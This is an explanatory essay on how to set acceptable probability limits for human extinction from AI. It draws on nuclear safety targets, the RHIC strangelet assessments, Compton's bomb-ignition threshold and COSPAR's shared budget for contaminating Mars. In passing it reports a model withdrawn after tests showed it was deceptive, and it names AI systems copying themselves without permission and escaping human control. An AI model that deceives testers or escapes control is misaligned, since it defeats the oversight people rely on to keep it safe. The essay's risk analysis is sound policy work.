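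Russell's step from the nuclear limit to a limit for extinction is lenient. If a meltdown kills 10,000 people, a probability of one in ten million a year means 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low, the yearly probability of killing eight billion people would have to be about 10⁻¹³, which is between 8,000 and 80,000 times stricter than Russell's limit. In the podcast, one in 100 billion and one in a trillion come up briefly before Russell settles on one in 100 million.

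Russell also defends the limit by comparing it with natural dangers. On the podcast, Russell put the background risk of extinction from events such as asteroid impacts between one in 500 million and one in a billion a year, so the limit of one in 100 million is five to ten times higher. Two days earlier, Russell had given a stricter standard in pre-trial testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell testified that the risk from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk", but also put the acceptable level near one in 100 million per year.

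Applying the US nuclear goal's method to extinction would give a much stricter limit. The NRC compares accidental deaths from nuclear power with other accidental deaths, and cancers with other cancers, and allows an increase of 0.1% in each. If AI were allowed to add only 0.1% to Russell's background risk of extinction, the limit would be one or two in a trillion a year.

### The missing period

Russell's limit is a yearly probability, but the estimates of 10 to 25% have no common period. Nobody can divide one by the other without choosing a period. Whitworth doesn't report which yearly risk Russell had in mind, but the published ratio allows a reconstruction:

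10⁻⁸ × 100,000 = 10⁻³, and 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 = 10⁻³.

Both ends of the range therefore fit a risk of 0.1% a year, which is about what a 10% risk becomes when spread evenly over a century. Russell may have reasoned differently or spoken loosely, but this assumption reproduces the published figures almost exactly. The table shows how the ratio changes with the estimate and the period.

| Estimate of extinction risk | Risk per year | Ratio to a limit of 10⁻⁸ | Ratio to a limit of 10⁻⁹ |
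|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over a century | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
| 25% over a century | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10% over 20 years | 0.53% | 530,000 | 5.3 million |
| 10% over a decade | 1.05% | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| 25% over a decade | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 10% in one year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 25% in one year | 25% | 25 million | 250 million |

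The ratio ranges from about 100,000 to 250 million. Using a year instead of a century changes it by a factor of nearly 100, more than either the disagreement between the estimates or the range of Russell's limit does.

Russell's ratio also varies. On The Diary Of A CEO, he compared a limit of one in 100 million a year with an estimate of 25% and said that the companies were off by "multiple millions". The ratio reaches two million only if the 25% covers about 14 years or less. If it covered a century, as the newspaper figures suggest the 10% estimate does, the ratio would be only 290,000.

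Some estimates do specify a time period. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. That is at least 1 million to 10 million times Russell's limit.

Even a decade may be the wrong period if the danger is concentrated in a single event. In Handelsblatt (2026), a German newspaper, Russell described the industry's estimates of 10 to 50% as the chance of extinction if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans in every respect. These estimates are conditional on building AGI and have no time period. The FAA doesn't let manufacturers average a landing risk over a whole flight. By the same reasoning, a regulator might assign the whole risk to the year when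 AGI arrives, which gives the largest ratios in the table.

A risk estimate that assumes AGI is built also has to be multiplied by the chance of building it. Russell told Handelsblatt there is roughly a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs will come before the investment bubble bursts. With that figure, a 10 to 50% risk given AGI becomes a 2.5 to 12.5% risk from AGI built before the bubble bursts. Russell expects AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts first, so most of the remaining risk is postponed.

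None of these choices brings the estimates close to the limit. A 10% risk would have to be spread over more than ten million years to fall to 10⁻⁸ a year. Even a risk of one in 10,000 for the whole century is about 10⁻⁶ a year, which is 100 to 1,000 times Russell's limit. So Russell's conclusion that the industry's own estimates are far too high still holds. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much safer developers would have to make AI, because it is no more reliable than the 25% estimate, which Russell called a "seat of the pants guess" on the podcast.

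Popular comparisons can leave out the unit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says almost nobody would tolerate a risk like AI's from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and gives the hypothetical example of Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A one-in-ten chance of a single crash among thousands of aircraft over several decades would be an excellent record. Likewise, the core damage target for existing reactors permits a better-than-even chance of a meltdown somewhere in the world within 20 years. The comparison is frightening only if the catastrophe would kill everyone at once, as extinction would.

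### One system or all AI

Russell's two comparisons suggest different exposure units. Meltdown targets apply to each reactor, so a limit derived from them would naturally apply to each AI system. A limit derived from asteroid risk would naturally cover all AI together, because that risk is a total for the whole planet.

Russell's wording doesn't settle whether the limit applies to each company or to the total risk. Whitworth quotes Russell on the danger of "our AI systems", and on the podcast Russell wanted companies to prove that the risk is below one in 100 million a year, which sounds like a test for each company. But a limit on the total fits better with the testimony in PC Gamer, which is about the risk that "the human race would accept", and with the podcast discussion, which starts from the chance of extinction that people should be willing to live with.

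For the example industry, a shared limit of 10⁻⁸ a year permits a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ over 20 years. Split equally, that limit would allow each model 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each model is allowed the full 10⁻⁸, the 20-year total rises to 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000. The permitted yearly risk from AI would then be 100 to 200 times the background risk that Russell described, which is hard to reconcile with a limit based on that background.

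The unit also affects the ratio. Estimates such as Hubinger's cover all AI, so comparing them with a limit for one system overstates how far the risk exceeds the limit. If the example industry's 200 models in a decade contribute equally and independently to a 10% risk, each has a risk of about 0.05%. That is 53,000 to 530,000 times Russell's limit, fairly close to the published ratio of 100,000 to a million. Russell's ratio could therefore fit a risk per system over a decade about as well as a total risk over a century. But if one shared flaw would make every model dangerous, dividing the risk among them would understate the risk from each.

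It is also unclear which event the limit covers. On the podcast, Russell first applied the limit of one in 100 million to extinction and then to "extinction or loss of control". Humans might lose control of a model and later regain it. The nuclear targets make a similar distinction, allowing core damage to be ten times as frequent as a large release. Giving loss of control the same limit as extinction is much stricter, and makes sense mainly if nobody could regain control.

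### What Russell has said since

In January 2026 Russell told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction would presumably be "zero". Zero is the only limit that doesn't depend on the exposure unit, since zero per hour is also zero per century. But no developer could demonstrate zero risk, and no activity with any chance of causing extinction could meet the limit. The remark fits another comparison in Whitworth, in which the whole world boards a plane that never lands. On that flight, a risk of one in 100 million a year would add up to 1% after about a million years.

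Russell also proposed red lines to Handelsblatt, which are things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Such a ban has no stated probability, but a regulator would still need to decide in practice how small the chance of a violation has to be, because a developer can test only a limited number of situations.

At a summit in New Delhi in February, Russell urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported. That would resemble the separate nuclear targets for core damage and large releases. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as saying at the same summit that governments were letting companies play Russian roulette with every human being. In Russian roulette, the unit of exposure is one pull of the trigger. Russell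 didn't specify the equivalent for AI, which could be a training run, a release or the first AGI.

Later in 2026, OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes Russell's reaction, "I think it's about time", and attributes the view in its headline to him. If alignment is impossible, no company building such systems could prove that it meets a limit of one in 100 million, and the limit would work as a ban. Russell had already argued on the podcast that asking for proof bans nothing, and that a company that says it doesn't know how to provide the proof is claiming that humanity has no right to protect itself.

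## Particle colliders and the first atomic bomb

Physicists have considered whether an experiment could end life on Earth at least twice, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and before a particle collider opened in New York State in 2000. Both assessments gave figures for the destruction of all human life, so nobody has to adapt a limit meant for plane crashes or meltdowns. But the figures still need an exposure unit, and the physicists who assessed the collider drew the wrong conclusion from theirs.

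### 500 million years of collisions

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. In 1999 some people worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. Most kinds of strangelet would be harmless, but a stable, negatively charged one would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the planet. Physicists thought this very unlikely, because theory suggests that strangelets small enough to come out of a collision would fall apart, and that stable ones would have a positive charge.

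Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on the risk that relied on observation more than on this theory. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which have been colliding in space for billions of years. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and the paper reasons that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added 50% to that number. It follows that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC's designers planned 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, so the limit on the risk is

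10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the ten-year run.

Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That period is 1 divided by 2 × 10⁻⁹, the limit on the annual risk. If the risk were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes in 500 million years would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out the mistake to the team in January 2000. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he explains that the limit shows only that RHIC would be unlikely to destroy the Earth very early in such a run. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a legal study of dangerous government research, Johnson (2016) compares the claim to saying that a house is safe for 100 years on land that floods once a century.

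At that limit, RHIC could run for 500 years, not 500 million, before the total risk reached one in a million. Dar and colleagues also considered the possibility that strangelets consume stars very slowly. That made the limit 100 times weaker, and they repeated the mistake by calling five million years of operation safe.

### A "comfortable" margin

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that theory alone ruled it out. They also used the Moon's survival to calculate limits on the risk. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, so if collisions between heavy nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, strangelets made by cosmic rays would probably have destroyed it long ago.

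The limits depend on which natural collisions are similar enough to RHIC's. The table gives the limits for the ten-year run. For the revised version, it also gives the expected deaths, which are the probability multiplied by the world's population at the time (six billion).

| Natural collisions treated as similar | First version | Revised version | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
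| Gold with iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

For gold hitting iron at RHIC's energies, the closest match to the experiment, the revised upper limit on the probability of disaster was 1, so the Moon's survival did not rule out any probability.

According to Kent, the first version described limits of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It also described the result from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, as 10⁸ times below the value required for safety. That value would therefore be 0.2 a year, which means the Earth would be destroyed once every five years on average. Both teams seem to have treated the collider as safe as long as it would cause no more than about one catastrophe on average.

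Kent suggests how this might have happened. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. But if the chance of disaster were only one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a large risk but almost none against a risk of one in 10,000. Excluding a risk at the usual 95% level requires an expected number of about three, which would make all the limits in the table three times higher.

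After Kent raised these problems, Busza and colleagues refined their calculations, dropped the word "comfortable" and said they weren't trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that Busza and colleagues also conceded in the revision that strangelets with particular properties could invalidate every limit based on observation. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest in the ground near the collider, but decay long before it could drift into a star. Kent believes that the US government approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

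All these limits assume a planned amount of exposure. Johnson reports that by RHIC's 15th year, upgrades allowed many times more collisions than the original design and Brookhaven had begun using copper and uranium, all without a new safety assessment. With ten times the planned number of collisions, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would become 2 × 10⁻⁷. The limit per collision wouldn't change, but it assumes collisions between heavy nuclei like gold or lead at the planned energy.

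### Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Nobody had said what risk would be acceptable, so Kent tried to work it out. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is similar to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, but for an event that would kill all six billion people, it amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Risk analysts usually assume that societies are risk averse, which means that a small chance of a huge loss is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected amount. On that assumption, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of extinction would be at least as unacceptable as 120 certain deaths.

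De Rújula, one of the three physicists who wrote the CERN paper, told New Scientist that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". The most likely number of deaths is zero, as it is for almost every rare accident, but a regulator who ignored expected deaths for that reason would have no grounds for treating a risk to a city as worse than the same risk to a village.

Keeping expected deaths below one would require a probability below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Kent reaches a much stricter limit by comparing extinction with nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB) required the yearly risk of serious harm to health from a waste site to be below 10⁻⁵, and wanted efforts to reduce it to continue until it was below 10⁻⁶. These figures applied to the "critical group", the people whose homes or habits expose them most. The group typically has between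 a few and a few hundred members, and Kent uses five:

10⁻⁶ × 5 people = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ people ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent concludes that, because of risk aversion, an acceptable risk of extinction should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. A critical group of 300 would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead.

The main limit from Dar and colleagues is two million times higher than Kent's, and even the lowest limit in the table, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, is 2,000 times higher. Busza and colleagues did suggest that the supernova argument could give a limit of about 10⁻²¹ for the whole run if iron could substitute for gold and lower energies for RHIC's. That would easily meet Kent's limit, but it is 13 orders of magnitude below the figure Dar and colleagues got from the same argument, mostly because of those two assumptions.

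### Risk per person or per facility

The NRPB's figures limit individual risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk from it equals the probability of extinction, and the same waste rule can be read as permitting a 10⁻⁶ yearly risk of extinction. Kent instead holds constant the expected deaths from one facility, which gives a limit 1.2 billion times lower (six billion people divided by five).

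The case for the individual reading is that it is what the rule literally requires and that it treats people equally. Someone living near a waste site and someone exposed to a dangerous experiment would each face one chance in a million. It would be hard to explain to the first person why the second deserves a billion times more protection.

However, the NRPB wrote its rule for small groups. Applied to everyone on Earth, the rule would permit thousands of expected deaths a year, as would Britain's individual limit for nuclear power. British nuclear regulators set a stricter target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people.

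Kent's reading also has a weakness, because it depends on how many facilities there are. If the world had 1,000 similar waste sites, it would be accepting 1,000 times as many expected deaths from nuclear waste as Kent's calculation assumes. An extinction limit based on that total would be about 10⁻¹² a year. What should count as a facility for AI is also unclear. In the example industry, a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year permits a total risk of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ over 20 years if all AI counts as one facility, and 4 × 10⁻¹³ if each model does. The second total is 20 times the first, a small difference compared with the factor of a billion between the two readings.

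The period also matters for individual risk. Johnson notes that US regulators often act when someone's risk of death reaches one in a million, and contrasts this with the one-in-10,000 risk to the whole planet that Busza and colleagues had called comfortable. The US figure covers a lifetime, at least for cleaning up polluted sites. Spread over 70 years, one in a million is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which is 70 times stricter than the British figure.

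### Counting future people

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Kent makes a rough estimate of their number by supposing that ten billion people, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

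This step is more controversial, as Kent acknowledges. The NRPB said that future people should have at least as much protection as people alive now, which Kent takes as some support for counting future lives. But the NRPB was concerned with waste that could harm people who will exist. It doesn't follow that failing to bring people into existence is a loss of the same kind. Kent asks who would bear that loss, and suggests considering whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Someone who thinks it wouldn't be has little reason to accept the stricter limit.

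The number of future people is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* cites an analysis that puts it between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴. Applying Kent's method to that range gives yearly limits from 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ down to 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰. No test or calculation could distinguish such probabilities from zero, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger.

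### The asteroid test

Some people involved in the policy discussions at Brookhaven and CERN considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural extinction risk from asteroids or, in a stricter version, very much smaller. Astronomers estimate that the probability of an asteroid 10 km across hitting the Earth is about 10⁻⁸ a year. If such an impact had roughly a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity, the natural risk would be about 10⁻⁹ a year.

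The main limit from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, narrowly fails the asteroid test, which allows 10⁻⁹ a year. The lowest limit from the Moon passes easily, while the other two fail. Stuart Russell's limit for AI, one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) a year, is ten times what the asteroid test allows.

Kent doesn't see why an existing risk should justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for arguing that far more die of natural causes. The asteroid risk is also partly avoidable, since scientists are working on ways to deflect asteroids. Still, Kent reports that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

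The test also doesn't specify whether the 10⁻⁹ applies to each artificial risk or to all of them combined. As with Russell's limit, it makes more sense to compare the combined risk with natural risk.

### Benefits and other objections

One criticism of Kent's limits is that they account for an experiment's harms but not its benefits. Kent accepts this in part. The judgement about 120 deaths already allows for benefits, because it assumes people would reject the collider despite what physicists might learn from it. The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is harder to defend, because the chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves many lives could be well above 10⁻¹⁵. Kent adds that benefits may justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible.

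This objection is more serious for AI, which has more direct uses than a collider. Suppose an AI system saves one life a year by improving a medical treatment. If we count only expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, that benefit would offset an extinction risk of about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or 125,000 times Kent's limit. A regulator who was risk-averse or concerned for future people would accept less risk for the same benefit, but would have to decide how much less.

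Critics also told Kent that such strict limits might stop many ordinary activities and make progress impossible. Kent replies that nobody has shown this, and that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bounds on the risk from RHIC. This is a good reply for strangelets, whose behaviour follows from a well-established theory. It is less convincing for AI because researchers, as AI Impacts observes, have no agreed way to calculate the extinction risk.

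Another objection is that people willingly risk their lives for pleasure, so perhaps humanity shouldn't worry too much about very small risks either. Kent answers that public policy counts lives because nearly everyone values them, and that no other basis for policy has as much agreement.

Kent recommends that society agree on limits well before any risky experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. Brookhaven published its safety review only months before RHIC was due to start, and the lab's director chose the reviewers.

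### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, reported this concern to Arthur Compton, who headed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

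Compton's threshold is about three billion times Kent's yearly limit. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton accepted that risk to avoid defeat in a world war, though Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. AI Impacts quotes Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, as saying that an acceptable extinction risk from AI "might be as high as" 2% if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions. That is nearly 7,000 times Compton's threshold. Both figures apply to a single decision with a particular benefit, so converting either to a yearly limit requires assuming how often such decisions arise.

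Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in a 1976 letter, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The Los Alamos calculations showed that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They gave a margin of safety, and Kent found nothing in them that would yield a probability of three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) reports Bethe's view that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In a 1991 interview, Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried years later.

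Kent thinks Buck probably reported Compton accurately, because Compton never corrected an account that made the decision look reckless. If so, the figure is good evidence of the risk Compton was willing to take, though worthless as an estimate of the actual risk. An addendum to Horgan's article miscopies the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

Compton's three-in-a-million threshold makes sense as a statement of how sure the scientists had to be that the bomb would not ignite the air. Bethe was right that the air had no random tendency to catch fire in three tests out of every million, but a probability can also describe how sure someone is of a calculation. Even a physicist who had proved ignition impossible could reasonably leave a tiny chance that the proof contained a mistake.

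### Many tests and one question of physics

Governments have carried out roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. If Compton's threshold had applied to each test separately, and the risks had been independent, the total permitted risk would have been

1 − (1 − 3 × 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Only about 500 of the tests took place in the atmosphere, and counting just those gives 0.15%.

Adding up the risk from each test is a mistake if the bombs are similar in design. The laws of physics either allow such a bomb to ignite the air or they don't, so every test shares the same uncertainty. The online discussion *forestalling atmospheric ignition* points out that once one bomb has exploded and people are still alive, the question is settled. The total risk from 2,000 identical tests is therefore three in a million, the same as the risk from the first.

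The result changes if ignition also requires bad luck, such as unusual weather. In every row of the table, the first test has the same three-in-a-million risk. The rows differ in the chance that ignition is possible at all and the chance that, if it is possible, any one test would cause it.

| Chance that ignition is possible | Chance per test if it is possible | Total risk from 2,000 tests | Risk from the next test after 2,000 safe ones |
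|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | certain | 0.0003% | 0 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.03% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.26% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| certain | 3 in a million | 0.6% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

A limit of three in a million per test therefore permits a total risk that varies by a factor of 2,000, depending on what the uncertainty is about. The last column shows how much reassurance a safe record provides. Surviving one test removes the risk if a single test would have been enough to cause disaster, but even 2,000 safe tests provide hardly any reassurance if disaster depends almost entirely on luck.

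RHIC involves both kinds of uncertainty. The laws of physics either allow dangerous strangelets or they don't, but even if they do, any one collision would be very unlikely to make one. The total risk therefore grows with the number of collisions, but it cannot exceed the probability that dangerous strangelets can exist. Brookhaven physicists have cited the lack of trouble so far as evidence of safety. Johnson objects that a strangelet could grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed, so the lack of trouble may not even show that past collisions were harmless.

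A safe test of one bomb is also weaker evidence that a different bomb is safe. Bethe (1946) wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins" and that future ones probably would be too, but he thought a new analysis was essential before anyone tested an improved design. The natural exposure unit for ignition was therefore a new design, since repeated tests of an old one added almost no risk.

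The same reasoning suggests counting AI risk per new model more than per copy-hour, at least for dangers that would appear soon after release. If a model has run safely in 100,000 copies for a year, another hour of the same work probably adds little risk. Its successor may have abilities that no earlier model had, which makes the earlier record weaker evidence that the successor is safe. If Compton's threshold applied to each of the example industry's 400 models and their risks were independent, the total risk would be 0.12%. If a single shared fact determined whether all of them were safe, the total would be 0.0003%. Developers who change their training methods and add new abilities with each release can't assume that the lower figure applies.

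## Mars missions: one budget divided among nations

In the 1960s, scientists from the countries exploring space agreed on one limit for the risk that all their missions together would contaminate Mars, and then divided it among the nations. This agreement is the clearest precedent for a shared budget. The scientists worried that microbes from Earth might survive the trip on a spacecraft and spread, so that nobody could ever tell whether Mars had life of its own. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organisation founded in 1958, set the limit.

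Contaminating Mars would damage science, and perhaps Martian life, but it wouldn't kill anyone. COSPAR's limit of one in 1,000 is therefore no guide to a tolerable risk of human extinction. At that probability, the expected deaths would be eight million. The way COSPAR divided the limit among nations is more useful, because contamination could be impossible to undo and every mission exposes the same planet, much as every AI model exposes the same human population.

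### From each spacecraft to the whole period

In 1959 NASA ordered the sterilisation of any spacecraft that might hit another world, which strictly meant killing every microbe on board. Meltzer's history of NASA's efforts to prevent contamination, *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), explains that the agency soon found this impractical, because treatment harsh enough to kill everything could also ruin the equipment. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to 10⁻⁴. A NASA conference adopted that figure as its goal, so the goal reflected what engineers could achieve more than how much risk anyone thought tolerable.

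COSPAR used the same figure in 1964. A spacecraft built to land had to have less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of carrying a single live microbe. An unsterilised craft that flew past or orbited the planet could have at most a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of hitting it by accident. These were separate allowances, so the total grew with the number of flights. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) cites a forecast from the time of 60 landers and 30 other missions. At the limits, the chance of at least one live microbe on a lander or one accidental impact would have been about

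60 × 10⁻⁴ + 30 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

Twice as many missions would have doubled it.

COSPAR then limited the total probability instead. A subcommittee recommended in 1966, and COSPAR agreed in 1969, that the probability of contaminating a planet should be no more than 10⁻³ over the whole "period of biological exploration", the time scientists needed to search the planet for life. One version of this period was the 20 years from 1968 to 1988.

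Of the total budget of 10⁻³, the United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, and all other nations together received 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. These shares followed an estimate of how many missions each nation would fly, according to *Scientific and Technical Services for Development of Planetary Quarantine Measures* (Bacon, 1972), a contractor's report to NASA. Bacon had no official estimates for Venus and Jupiter and arbitrarily assumed that the United States had half the budget. If the Soviet Union had also assumed half for itself, nothing would have remained for other nations.

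### NASA's account

NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions by type and by how many similar missions NASA expected to fly. Hall writes in *Planetary Quarantine* that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A flyby could often meet its limit through reliable guidance alone, without the expensive decontamination that landers needed.

Bacon's company, Exotech Systems, kept a running account that it called an "allocation bank". In October 1972 the American account for Mars stood as follows.

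| Use of the American share | Probability of contaminating Mars |
|---|---|
| Spent so far | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Allocated to current missions | 20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Held for future missions | 22 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total (rounded) | 44 × 10⁻⁵ |

The figure for current missions matches the allocation for Viking, a pair of landers due for launch in 1975. NASA first gave each Viking mission 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ for both. According to Meltzer, it raised the combined limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded. According to Bacon, the rule behind such increases was that when part of a mission went well, the quarantine officer could "recapture" the unused part of its allocation and give it to later missions.

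With a shared budget, someone also has to add up every nation's risks. COSPAR asked each launching nation for data on its missions. Exotech Systems' *Evaluation and Analytical Studies to Implement Planetary Quarantine Requirements* (1971) describes logs for Mars and Venus that included both American and Soviet flights. COSPAR committees reviewed these logs. The company also revised its estimates when scientists changed their minds about how easily microbes might grow, so the amount left in the budget could change without another launch.

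### Why COSPAR gave up the numbers

The calculation behind each allocation was roughly

P(contamination) ≈ m × g,

where m is the expected number of live microbes that a spacecraft releases and g is the chance that any one of them grows and spreads. Engineers could study m by counting microbes on surfaces and testing how many survived heat or radiation. The results were still rough. Meltzer reports estimates for a Viking-type landing capsule, apparently before sterilisation, that ranged from 100,000 microbes to a billion.

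The estimates of g were much worse, varying by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Research Council. A mission with an allocation of 10⁻⁴ could release at most 10⁻⁴/g microbes on average. Jaffe had put g at about 1, which would allow one microbe per 10,000 missions. In 1970 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, recommended 10⁻⁴, which would allow one microbe per mission. In 1978 a committee put g below 10⁻¹⁰ for most of the Martian surface, which would allow at least a million. The same budget could thus require almost perfect sterilisation or very little, depending on the estimate of g.

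The 1978 committee gave its figures reluctantly. Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981), in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, quote its objection: "The assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate." They add that each mission's allocation depended on an unreliable forecast of how many others would fly. By 1981, NASA had postponed further exploration of Mars until the 1990s, after the 20-year period would have ended. New data had also made the other planets look so hostile to life that most missions needed no precautions.

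The formula also left out the uncertainty that the microbes shared, although much of the doubt about each one's fate was doubt about Mars itself. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, imagine that Mars is either so hospitable that any microbe would spread or so hostile that none could, with a 10⁻⁴ chance that it is hospitable. Releasing 1,000 microbes then carries the same 10⁻⁴ risk of contamination as releasing one, but the formula gives a probability of about 10%. Harrison and North argue that unless the formula's assumptions match what scientists believe, its result is only an index of the threat, not a probability.

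NASA proposed a replacement in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. The new policy sorted missions into categories by destination and type, and specified precautions for each. A mission to a body of no biological interest needs no precautions, while a Mars lander needs clean-room assembly and a limit on its microbes. In the version the National Research Council described in 2006, a lander that wasn't looking for life could carry about 300,000 bacterial spores, the level on Viking before its final sterilisation. A lander looking for living organisms had to cut that by a factor of 10,000, to about 30, either on the whole lander or only on the parts that handled samples.

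COSPAR has amended the categories several times since. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that the guidance isn't legally binding, but countries use it to meet their duty under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to avoid harmful contamination. DiNicola (2026), in *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)*, reports that NASA policy still requires missions to reduce the probability of contamination to acceptable levels, especially when they visit places that might support life.

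The categories are easier to check than the old budget, but they still depend on a difficult estimate of g. The National Research Council points out that anyone who chooses a level of cleanliness to meet a given contamination limit implicitly assumes a value for it. There is also no longer a limit on the total across missions. Each mission has a separate allowance again, so if each lander may carry 300,000 spores, ten landers may carry three million.

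A shared budget for extinction from AI would have its own version of g, such as the chance that a model which escapes human control goes on to kill everyone. Space scientists could improve their estimates by sending probes to measure the temperature and look for water, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with AI.

### One in a million for the example industry

Suppose governments nevertheless limited the total risk of extinction from AI to 10⁻⁶ over the example industry's 20 years. Divided equally among the industry's 400 models, this illustrative budget gave each a share of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. With 800 models, each share would be half that.

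COSPAR's shares would divide the budget less evenly. The table gives 44% to each of the two largest developers and 4% to each of the other three.

| | Each of the two largest | Each of the three smaller |
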